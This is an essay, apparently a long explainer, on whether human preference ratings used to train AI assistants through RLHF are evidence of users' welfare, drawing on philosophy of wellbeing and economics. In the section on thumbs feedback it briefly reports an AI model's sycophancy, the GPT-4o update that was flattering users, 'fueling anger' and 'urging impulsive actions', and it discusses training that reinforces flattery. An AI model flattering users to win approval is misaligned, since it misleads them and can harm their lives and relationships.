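# Human preference ratings as evidence of what is good for users of AI assistants

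## What a rating is and what it would take to be evidence of welfare

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on human ratings, and consult these ratings when deciding which version to release. A rating is a recorded judgement of an assistant's answer. Someone picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or presses thumbs up or thumbs down. Whether ratings are also evidence of what is good for users is partly a question about statistics and partly a question about what it means for something to be good for a person.

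Suppose that a user, Nora, has fallen out with her sister, who missed their father's seventieth birthday without saying anything. Nora writes an angry message and asks an assistant whether to send it. She sees two answers side by side, with a request to pick the better one. In the first, the assistant tells her that her sister behaved badly, that the message is honest, and that she will feel better once she sends it. In the second, it tells her that her anger makes sense but that a message like this is hard to take back, suggests that it might be worth waiting until morning, and asks how she would like things to be between them by Christmas. Nora picks the first answer.

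The developer now knows only that Nora picked one text over the other on this occasion. The developer has no record of whether she sent the message, how her sister took it, or whether Nora was glad a month later.

### How clicks become behaviour

Developers use clicks like Nora's to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect ratings and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

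An AI assistant starts as a model that has learned only to continue text. When Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. After training on well-answered questions, the model stops changing the subject like this and begins to reply as people expect an assistant to.

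Many ratings come from annotators, whom developers pay, usually through a data company, to rate answers to prompts that mostly have nothing to do with the annotators' own lives. Annotators follow written instructions. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the book, Lambert points to the instructions OpenAI issued in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. In the book's chapter on preference data, he describes an early Anthropic interface in which the annotator talked with the model and marked a preference between two answers on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Training then kept only which answer the annotator preferred. Users also supply ratings, through side-by-side comparisons like Nora's and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Some developers train on these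 ratings, and others use them only to compare versions of a model.

Raters are asked to compare answers because judging is much easier than writing. Someone who could never write a good poem can often tell which of two is better. This is plausible for poems and for clear explanations, where everything the judge needs is on the screen. But much of what decides whether Nora got good advice is not on the screen, such as her sister's temper, the history of the last twenty years, and what happens next week. A comparison is also relative, so one answer would still have won if both had favoured sending the message.

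Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the question-answering model altered to output a number instead of text. The reward model receives a prompt with two rated answers, and training adjusts it until it tends to give the higher number to the answer the rater preferred. A formula converts the gap between the two numbers into the probability that a person would pick one answer over the other. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. If most raters prefer answers that express approval when someone is angry, it will give such answers high scores.

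In the last step, the assistant generates several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also limit how much this training can change the assistant, because the score only approximates what they want and training can over-optimize it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs. With either method, a later user who is angry with a brother may see only one answer, which training has already shifted towards what people like Nora approve of.

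### What human ratings still do in 2026

Human ratings were once the main signal at this stage of training, but developers now use other signals too. For mathematics and code, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and developers reward answers that pass. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert describes a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. Its rubric contains hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles, such as engaging language. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, present rubrics as a remedy for the opacity of a single preference score.

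AI models also do much of the comparing that annotators used to do. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model receives two answers and a principle from a written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. AI comparisons are attractive partly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates, that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but have biases that training then builds into the model.

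AI companies still use human ratings, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI says less specifically that GPT-5.6's training data include information that users and human trainers provide or generate. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude that was written largely at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback still plays "a central role". According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, although the leading companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

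The share probably matters less than which questions the ratings are used for. Developers use preferences when a question has no right answer to check against, and no program can test whether Nora should send the message. Someone could write a rubric with the item "mentions that she cannot unsend it", but whoever includes that item has already taken a view about what is good for Nora.

### Rating, preference, choice and welfare

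People can easily conflate four things when they go from "Nora clicked on this answer" to "this is what Nora wants", and then to "this is what is good for Nora".

Nora's rating is a click that chooses between two pieces of text, and many features of the text can influence it. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data. Raters favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, and the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on their choice. Nora may have chosen the approving answer because it began by taking her side.

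A preference is a person's comparative attitude, all things considered, to two or more options. The options that matter most to Nora are a life in which she has sent the message and one in which she hasn't. She can enjoy the approving answer more and still prefer to stay on speaking terms with her sister. It is also unclear how settled preferences are. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that preferences drift over time. They also report a minority view in economics, which they trace to Albert Hirschman, that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, Nora might want to hurt her sister and wish that she didn't.

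A choice is something a person does, and it doesn't settle what she preferred. Nora might send the message because it is midnight and the phone is in her hand, or hold back only because she wrongly believes that her sister is ill. Lambert credits the economist Amartya Sen with the general point that choice and preference are different. Sharma and colleagues found real cases close to Nora's, in which users sent messages that an assistant had drafted for them and then regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

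Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, but on most views Nora can get exactly what she prefers and be worse off for it. It is also unclear which answer serves her welfare. The message might end the relationship, but if Nora has kept quiet about this sort of thing since she was twelve, an honest argument might be best for them both.

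RLHF does not separate these things. Lambert and colleagues trace its parts to different fields. The algorithms come from control engineering, where the quantity to be minimized is something like the energy a machine uses, and an engineer can say exactly what counts as good performance. Preferences have no such standard, but RLHF converts them into a reward and optimizes it in the same way. Lambert and colleagues therefore describe a reward model as a target for optimization and deny that it accurately represents human values. A developer needs a further argument to conclude from a rising reward score that welfare is rising.

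### When a rating is a welfare signal

That argument can succeed even if ratings and welfare are different things, just as smoke is good evidence of fire. An observation is a welfare signal, as the term is used here, if it raises the probability that an answer was good for the user. An answer is good if the user's life goes better with it than it would have gone without it. A thumbs up is therefore a welfare signal if P(good | thumbs up) is greater than P(good).

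To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose that half of an assistant's answers are good for the user, and that good answers get a thumbs up 80% of the time and bad ones 40%. Out of 1,000 answers, the 500 good ones get 400 thumbs up and the 500 bad ones get 200. So 400 of the 600 approved answers are good, and a thumbs up raises the probability that an answer is good from 50% to 67%.

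Now suppose that the bad answers are flattering and users approve of 90% of them. The good answers still get 400 thumbs up, but the bad ones get 450. Only 400 of the 850 approved answers are good, so a thumbs up lowers the probability that an answer was good for the user from 50% to 47%. A thumbs down raises it to 67%, because users give one to 100 good answers and only 50 bad ones.

Users approved of good answers equally often in both cases, but they approved of bad ones at different rates. A thumbs up is evidence of welfare exactly when good answers get it more often than bad ones do. The overall share of good answers affects only how much a thumbs up shifts the probability that an answer is good. If 90% of answers were good, a thumbs up would raise that probability to about 95% in the first case and lower it to about 89% in the second. A high approval rate therefore shows very little by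 itself, and in the original cases the flattering assistant had the higher rate, 85% against 60%.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supports both cases. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of merit. The company had added thumbs data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model, on the reasonable ground that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It began withdrawing the update within days, after finding that the model was, among other things, "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", and it concluded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

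Both cases can hold within one product. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers are about things like spreadsheets and recipes and follow the first set of rates, while the other 100 are personal advice and follow the second. If half the answers in each group are good, a thumbs up raises the overall probability that an answer is good from 50% to 64%. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that a thumbs up is good evidence of welfare, which would be wrong for conversations like Nora's.

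Nobody can read these rates off a log of clicks, because the log does not record which answers were good. The usual case for trusting ratings relies on a chain instead: ratings reflect preferences, and satisfying preferences is good for people. Chains of this sort are weaker than they look. If ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with preferences, and preferences had a correlation of 0.7 with welfare, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ratings and welfare could still have no correlation at all. So the links have to be strong, and there are quite a few of them:

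1. Getting what one prefers has to be good for one, at least usually.
2. The rating has to match what the person would choose for their own life. An annotator who rates answers to Nora's question has no sister to lose.
3. The information has to survive pooling, when many raters who disagree with one another feed a single score.
4. A judgement that takes a minute has to predict how things go over the following weeks.
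5. The connection has to survive training, which strengthens whatever raises the score, flattery included.
6. The judgement has to be the user's own. If Nora has got used to letting the assistant settle her family quarrels, her approval may mostly reflect her reliance on it.
7. The desires behind the judgement have to be a fair guide to her good. People trim their wants to fit narrow or unjust circumstances, and an assistant that Nora consults every day can itself change what she wants.

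Even if Nora's rating is not good evidence of her welfare, that alone does not entitle a developer to disregard it. Disregarding it for her own good replaces her judgement about her life with the developer's, and that needs a separate justification.

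## When getting what one prefers is good for a person

Even if Nora's click showed the developer exactly what she prefers, all things considered, she could still be worse off for getting it. Whether she would be worse off depends partly on what is good for a person in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is good only as a means.

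A preference could bear on welfare in three ways. Getting what one prefers can cause welfare, as when someone prefers the window seat and then enjoys the view. It can be part of welfare, if a life goes better simply because things turn out as the person wanted. Or a preference can be merely evidence of what is good for the person. A child's reaching for a glass of water, for example, is evidence that the child is thirsty, and the thirst is why the water does the child good.

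### Three theories of welfare

Hedonists think that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so getting what one prefers is good only when it causes pleasure or prevents pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how intense it is and how long it lasts. Nora's enjoyment of an answer that takes her side counts a little, and her click may be an accurate sign of it. But the enjoyment is mild and lasts a few minutes, while the answer may lead to years of awkward Christmases. A hedonist who wants to learn about Nora's welfare from her click therefore has to treat it mainly as a forecast of how she will feel later.

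The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. The machine would give someone the experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life, and they would never know that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and not just to feel as though they had. An assistant can offer a modest version of the machine by telling a man that his dull manuscript is brilliant. If he never finds out and his pleasure lasts, a hedonist has to count the flattery as good for him. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure, which would explain why the machine repels them even if pleasure is all that matters. This reply may be hard to dismiss, and the entry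 warns against rejecting hedonism after a quick look at the machine.

Desire theorists think welfare consists in getting what one wants. On this view the flattered novelist is badly off, because he wanted to write a good book and hasn't. Desire theories owe much of their popularity to economics, since pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe what people choose. Economists usually speak of preferences, which compare options, but the difference matters little here. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, stresses that a preference is satisfied if the state of affairs it concerns comes about, whether or not the person feels anything.

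Desire theories are the only theories of welfare on which getting what one prefers itself makes a life go well, so they give the most support to using ratings as evidence of what is good for users. Even on these theories, Nora's click is just evidence of what she wants, and her life goes better only if what she wants then happens.

Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some also include autonomy. On this view, a preference for something is at most evidence that it is good for the person, and it is good evidence to the extent that people want things because they recognize their worth. Critics call such lists elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits a person only if they also want or enjoy it.

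### Desires that do a person no good

The simplest desire theory is that people are better off to the extent that they get what they currently want. Suppose Nora's father had quietly asked her sister to stay away from the party. Nora doesn't know this, so she wants to send the message, but she gains nothing by sending it. A desire theorist can answer that Nora has other, more important desires, such as being fair and keeping her relationship with her sister, and that sending the message frustrates them. This answer handles many cases of false belief, but it also makes her welfare depend on all her desires together, and a click shows at most one of them.

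The Stanford entry describes a mother who forbids her son to go to a nightclub. The son holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger to get back at her. That may be his strongest desire at that moment, but he would clearly be better off putting the gun down. A desire theorist should therefore consider how well a person's desires are satisfied over their whole life.

Adding up satisfied desires over a life also causes problems. Derek Parfit imagined a highly addictive drug that is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it causes a very strong desire for more every morning, and going without it hurts. Someone who took it for fifty years would satisfy more than 18,000 strong desires, yet nobody has a reason to start. The usual response is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life, such as the desire not to be an addict. The philosopher Voorhoeve argues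 that such concerns count against the whole approach. People care about which preferences they have, but they can change their minds about which are good to have, so it is unclear which of their standards should be used.

Other desires have nothing to do with the person's own life. In another of Parfit's examples, someone meets a sick stranger, hopes that the stranger recovers, and forgets the meeting. The stranger recovers years later. It is hard to believe that this made the first person's life go better. A desire theorist could respond by counting only desires about one's own life, but would then have to say which desires those are. A daughter's exam results are presumably part of her mother's life in some way, and people often ask assistants about such things.

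### What a better-informed Nora would want

A young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood can stay there as a monk or leave and become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives are like, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but he might have been happier as a gardener. Cases like this led Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) to tie welfare to the desires people would have if they were fully informed.

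One way to do this is to ask what an informed Nora would want for herself. If she knew exactly how her sister would respond, she might want to phone at once. The other way, which Railton favoured, is to ask what the informed Nora would want for the actual Nora, who is furious and doesn't know how her sister would respond. The informed Nora might well want the actual Nora to put the phone down and go to bed. David Sobel, a leading critic of informed-desire theories, grants that Railton's version avoids confusing the interests of two such different people.

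Critics still doubt that the informed person has much authority over what is good for the actual person. Connie Rosati objects that someone who knew everything relevant might have changed so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept her judgment. Sobel worries that nobody could understand all the lives a person might lead from a single point of view. A person may have to live a life of unquestioned faith to know what it is like, and nobody can do that while remembering other lives.

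A fully informed person can also have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her, and others think the case refutes the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if fully informed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty that matters for advice. If the actual Nora has no wish to wait until morning, waiting satisfies none of her desires. Someone who thinks waiting benefits her anyway has adopted an objective list theory of what is good for people, and is using imaginary desires to find out what is on the list.

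Fumagalli defends a more modest version that requires accurate information about the options, considered judgement and a degree of consistency, such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. The amount of information needed can vary with the person and the choice. This version does not depend on an all-knowing adviser, and it suggests that a developer could give people better information before asking what they prefer.

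Fumagalli also discusses a test by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that suits ratings fairly well. Under this test, one option is clearly better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with some feature that doesn't affect welfare, the test doesn't settle which option is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. A developer could show Nora the same two answers in the opposite order, or pad the cautious one to twice its length. If her pick changes, her original choice doesn't show what is good for her. But passing the test doesn't prove much either, since Nora could consistently prefer the answer that flatters her.

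### Hausman's evidential view

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. They point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They argue that economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, because in the right circumstances preferences reliably indicate what is good for people, whatever welfare turns out to be.

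Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the circumstances as three conditions on a person's choices:

- **Information:** the person has true beliefs about the available options.
- **Judgement:** the person is a competent judge of what serves their own well-being.
- **Aim:** the person is choosing with their own well-being in view.

Hersch's main example is a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who meets all three conditions won't drink it. Others might drink it because they don't know what arsenic is, or because they are in such a fragile state that death looks good to them. Someone might even drink it knowingly, to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains arsenic. Weakness of will can also break the link between what people prefer and what is good for them, as when a smoker keeps smoking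 though she knows she would be better off quitting.

To tell whether a person judges well, one needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough. Everyone agrees, without needing a theory of welfare, that enjoyment usually makes a life better and illness usually makes it worse. But when platitudes already show what is good for someone, there is little need to consult their preferences. Hersch therefore suggests a charitable reading of Hausman, in which one uses platitudes to learn in which kinds of situation people choose well, then trusts their choices in similar situations that the platitudes don't cover. Some AI researchers take a similar approach. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* proposes working from ingredients of wellbeing that most people accept, such as supportive relationships and meaningful work, without waiting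 for philosophers to agree.

People can learn that smoke is a sign of fire by seeing the two together, but they can't learn that preferences are a sign of welfare this way without some view of what welfare is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the evidential strategy therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved. Fumagalli agrees that it is hard to establish how reliable preferences are without a theory of welfare, and notes that Hausman accepts that people often fail to meet the conditions under which their preferences are good evidence.

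Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well. People are often decent judges of how their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction and records of how people feel from moment to moment are also evidence of welfare. These measures can conflict with preferences. In a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients' preferences had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients would therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain, as long as the pain faded towards the end. Hausman's view gives no reason to favour the preference over the pain record, or the reverse.

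Preferences can still be evidence of welfare if Hersch's objection is right, but the objection undermines the inference that developers can rely on them alone. If Nora clicks on the approving answer and says a month later that her life has got worse, the evidential view gives the developer no reason to trust the click over her later report. Clicks are cheaper to collect, but that doesn't make them a better measure of welfare.

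### Code, medicine and a break-up

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a program that renames 3,000 holiday photos by date. She runs two versions and prefers the one that finishes without errors. She wants tidy photos for her own use and knows what they are worth to her. She is also well informed, because she can open the folder and look, though she might not notice for years if the program overwrote photos taken in the same second. Her preference is still decent evidence that the version she chose was good for her.

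A patient's preferences can be good evidence of what matters to him without being any evidence of his diagnosis. Suppose a man asks whether he should worry about a mole that has changed shape. One answer reassures him and the other tells him to see a doctor this week. He wants what is good for him, but he doesn't know what the mole is, so his preference for the reassuring answer doesn't show that the mole is harmless. If a doctor had instead explained two treatments to him, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects, he could judge better than almost anyone which one suits his life.

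Advice on a break-up is harder. A woman who wonders whether to leave her partner of eleven years knows far more about the relationship than any assistant, but she doesn't know how she will feel in a year or what her partner would say if she raised the matter. Her judgement may be usually sound but poor the night after a fight. She may also want to stay for the children's sake, in which case she isn't aiming at her own good. Platitudes don't help much, because "don't stay with someone who makes you miserable" and "don't throw away eleven years over one bad month" are both sensible.

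How much harm a failed condition does depends on what people prefer when it fails. To use invented numbers, suppose that users prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time when all three conditions hold, and that the conditions hold in half of all cases. If users choose at random in the other half, they prefer the better answer 70% of the time overall, so their preferences are noisy but useful. If flattery or false comfort attracts them in the other half, and they prefer the better answer only 20% of the time there, the overall figure falls to 55%. With the same 20% rate, if the conditions held in fewer than about 43% of cases, users would usually prefer the worse answer.

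### Preferring something for someone else's sake

The condition about aims can fail even when the user makes no mistake. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. A person acts from sympathy if the thought of someone being tortured makes them feel sick and they try to stop it. They will feel better if they succeed. A person acts from commitment if the thought doesn't make them feel worse off, but they believe the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices are no longer a guide to their welfare.

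Hausman points out in *Philosophy of Economics* that whether a choice is self-interested depends on what the person prefers. Someone who prefers to sacrifice their interests to others isn't being self-interested when they act on that preference. Economists can easily miss this, because their theory of choice assumes only that people choose what they most prefer.

A daughter asks an assistant how to keep her father, who has dementia, at home. She gives a thumbs up to a workable plan, understanding it and knowing that it means giving up most of her evenings and probably a promotion. Her thumbs up is good evidence that the plan serves what she cares about, but poor evidence that it is good for her. A desire theorist could insist that she benefits because she gets what she most wants, but that makes it hard to explain how anyone could sacrifice their own good for someone else. Nora's case may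 be partly like this, if she wants to send the message because she thinks somebody ought to stand up for their father.

The plan can still be a good answer. An assistant that steered the daughter towards her own comfort would fail her in another way. So whether ratings track welfare is a separate question from whether an assistant should serve welfare.

### What an assistant could serve

The philosopher Iason Gabriel took up that question in a 2020 paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", which distinguishes six things that developers could try to align an AI system with. They come apart when Nora asks about her message:

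| Target | What the assistant would try to do for Nora |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer the question exactly as she typed it |
| Intentions | Help with what she meant by the question, which may be the quarrel as a whole |
| Revealed preferences | Give the kind of answer that her behaviour suggests she prefers |
| Ideal preferences | Give the answer she would want if she were informed and thinking clearly |
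| Interests | Give the answer that is best for her |
| Values | Do what is morally right, which includes being fair to her sister |

Training on users' ratings fits revealed preferences best. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that RLHF relies on a model in which people choose whatever gives them the most reward, with some random error. They also report a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same choices fit both a person who pursues their preferences and a person who does the opposite. Anyone who infers preferences from choices has therefore already assumed something about how people go wrong.

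Welfare belongs under interests, two rows below revealed preferences. To infer welfare from revealed preferences, a developer must rely on either a desire theory of welfare or Hausman's conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning assistants with the standards of a good assistant instead of with preferences, and say the people affected should negotiate those standards. This seems sensible in the case of the daughter with the workable plan. But the standards would presumably include concern for how users fare, so the developer would still need evidence of users' welfare.

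### Which theories leave room for ratings

Ratings can be evidence of welfare under all three families of theory, but the rater has to meet different conditions under each. If hedonism is true, Nora has to predict well how she will feel, and her pleasure in reading the answer must not outweigh that prediction in her rating. If a desire theory is true, her rating has to reflect a desire about her own life, preferably one she would keep if she learned why her sister stayed away. If an objective list theory is true, she has to recognize what is worth having and rate answers accordingly, including answers she doesn't enjoy reading.

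In most conversations a developer doesn't need to choose between these theories. Keeping her relationship with her sister is good for Nora if it makes her happy, if she wants it, or if close relationships are good in themselves, and usually all three are true. Tidy photos and a harmless mole are just as uncontroversial. Conversations differ much more in whether the user knows the relevant facts, judges well that day and is considering their own good.

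The theories do disagree about comforting falsehoods, such as the praise for the dull manuscript, which the novelist gives a thumbs up. A hedonist can accept his rating as evidence that the praise was good for him, as long as he stays happy. A desire theorist can't, because the novelist wanted to write a good book. Neither can an objective list theorist who counts knowledge or achievement as good for a person. A developer therefore can't interpret a high rating for flattery without taking a position on what welfare is.

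## How a rating differs from a choice made for oneself

When Nora buys a pair of walking boots, an economist will usually take the purchase as evidence that the boots are good for her. She knows her own feet and how far she walks. She has to pay, so she has a reason to think first, and the price gives some idea of how much the boots matter to her. If the boots give her blisters, she will find out within a week and buy a different pair next time.

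Her click on the approving answer is much weaker evidence of what is good for her. She gives up nothing by clicking, since she can read both answers whichever one she picks. If she sends the message and it goes badly, she may learn something about her sister, but she probably won't connect the result with her click, and she won't face the same two answers again. She does, however, know her own family better than any annotator does.

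### Choices, annotators' ratings and thumbs

| | A choice for oneself | An annotator's rating | A user's thumb or side-by-side pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose life is affected | Mainly the chooser's | Not the annotator's | The user's, if they act on the answer |
| What is at stake | The chooser gets one thing and gives up the others | Pay, and perhaps further work | Almost nothing in the click itself |
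| Which options are offered | Whatever the chooser can find and afford, usually including doing nothing | Answers that the developer supplies | One answer to approve or reject, or sometimes two to compare |
| What is known | The chooser's circumstances, and often how similar choices turned out | The prompt, the answers and the developer's instructions | The user's circumstances, but rarely what will follow from the answer |
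| Who decides to respond | The chooser, who lives with the result of not choosing too | The developer, who assigns the items | The user, who often doesn't bother |

The options offered limit what a rating can show. Nora might have done better to ring an old friend of the family, but she can't express that with a click. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is even more limited, since the user has no other answer to compare. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use feedback to train text-writing systems, warns that people who see a text in isolation may wrongly judge it to be good because they don't think of better alternatives.

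Users also decide whether to give feedback, and most give none. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 longer conversations with ChatGPT for messages showing satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as a thank you or a request for a revision. Only about 12.8% of the conversations contained any such message. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The study looked at written remarks, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons probably have the same problem.

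Approval rates can mislead when some users are more likely to respond than others. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are pleased with an answer and 200 are annoyed. If 5% of the pleased users and 15% of the annoyed ones press a button, the developer receives 40 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 57%, although 80% of users were pleased. The rate can also overstate how many users were pleased, if people who feel flattered are more likely to press the button than people who only received sensible advice. A developer can't correct for this without knowing something about the users who didn't respond.

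### Choices can go wrong too

People's own choices are also imperfect evidence of what is good for them. Boots are an easy case because Nora can try again. But she will decide only once whether to take a particular job abroad, and she will never find out how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently. Hausman's conditions of information, judgement and aim can fail for choices like this, just as they can for ratings.

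In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would choose what they expect to make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Respondents said which job they would choose, which they thought would give them a happier life, or both.

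Across all scenarios, the choice matched the prediction 83% of the time. The mismatches were systematic. With predicted happiness held fixed, respondents leaned towards options that they expected to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. They also chose the better-paid option more often than they predicted it would make them happier. Agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario and on how the researchers asked. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled decisions that students considered important in their own lives.

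Whether the other 17% of choices were mistakes depends on what welfare is. A hedonist would presumably say that someone who takes the well-paid job and expects to be less happy is choosing badly, unless the money makes other people happier. A desire theorist could answer that the person wanted status or security and got it. The study can't settle this, and both the choices and the happiness in it were hypothetical. If people predict their happiness badly, real choices could match real happiness less often than 83% of the time. Still, this modest evidence is more than a log of clicks can provide, because Benjamin and colleagues asked the same people about both their choices and their happiness.

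Some economists respond to such problems by keeping choice as the standard but discarding bad choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) combines this approach with the test described earlier, which is inconclusive when a person's choice changes with a feature of the situation that shouldn't matter. Such features include which option is labeled "default" and when the person chooses. Before applying the test, an economist may exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but Bernheim and Rangel want a good justification for each exclusion.

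Bernheim and Rangel are most cautious about self-control. Suppose that a man decides on Sunday to leave his phone in the kitchen overnight, but at eleven on Monday evening he takes it to bed and scrolls until one. The Sunday choice seems to show what is good for him, because he made it away from the temptation. They point out that someone could also argue the reverse, that people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment and are too intellectual about it beforehand. They think that his choices alone can't show which view is right, so they are willing to count both choices and accept the ambiguity.

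A developer could try something similar with ratings, such as ignoring clicks that people make when they are furious. This might well be an improvement, but the developer would need a reason from outside the clicks to trust Nora's calmer clicks over her angry ones.

Bernheim and Rangel defer to people's choices because people are choosing between the things being evaluated. If a planner has to give someone a red car or a green one, it makes sense to ask which the person would choose. Nora's click is like this only if the thing being evaluated is a text to read. She hasn't yet chosen whether to send the message, so even an economist who defines welfare by choice has no particular reason to defer to her click on whether to send it.

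### Good advice and advice that is good for someone

An annotator who compares the two answers to Nora's question isn't choosing for Nora either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators mostly make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than judging how good it is for the user overall. Similarly, a driving examiner can tell that someone drives well without knowing whether the journey is a good idea.

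If this is right, calling annotators' ratings "preferences" is misleading. An annotator might like an approving answer better and still mark a cautious one as better advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on such ratings learns some approximation of a standard, and is a reasonable guide only in the context where people gave the ratings. It doesn't represent what anyone prefers across the different parts of their life.

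The way developers recruit annotators fits this account. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%, while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% agreement among theirs. Selecting for agreement makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply a shared standard, as examiners do, but little sense if each is reporting what is good for their own life.

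Annotators don't always stick to the standard, however. Instructions are often vague, and *Bridging the Gap* points out that this can lead people to judge a slightly different task from the one intended. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often change their ratings when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own judgement to instil a norm they favour. An annotator who thinks assistants ought to discourage family rows might mark down the approving answer, whatever they thought of Nora's case.

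Judgements of this kind can still be evidence of welfare. Advice is good partly because it tends to help the people who receive it, so an annotator with a sound idea of good advice will tend to favour answers that help. The annotator also isn't angry with Nora's sister and gains nothing from hearing that Nora was right. A sensible stranger may be a better judge than Nora at midnight of whether she should sleep on it. But a stranger can only apply what is usually true, which may be wrong for Nora if she has kept quiet for years.

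Users are less tied to a standard because nobody tells them how to rate answers, and this makes their ratings harder to interpret. A thumbs up could mean that the answer was well written, that it made the user feel better, or that the user has decided to follow it.

### Why PRISM speaks of "contextual preferences"

The participants in one large dataset fall between annotators and users. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and were given no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

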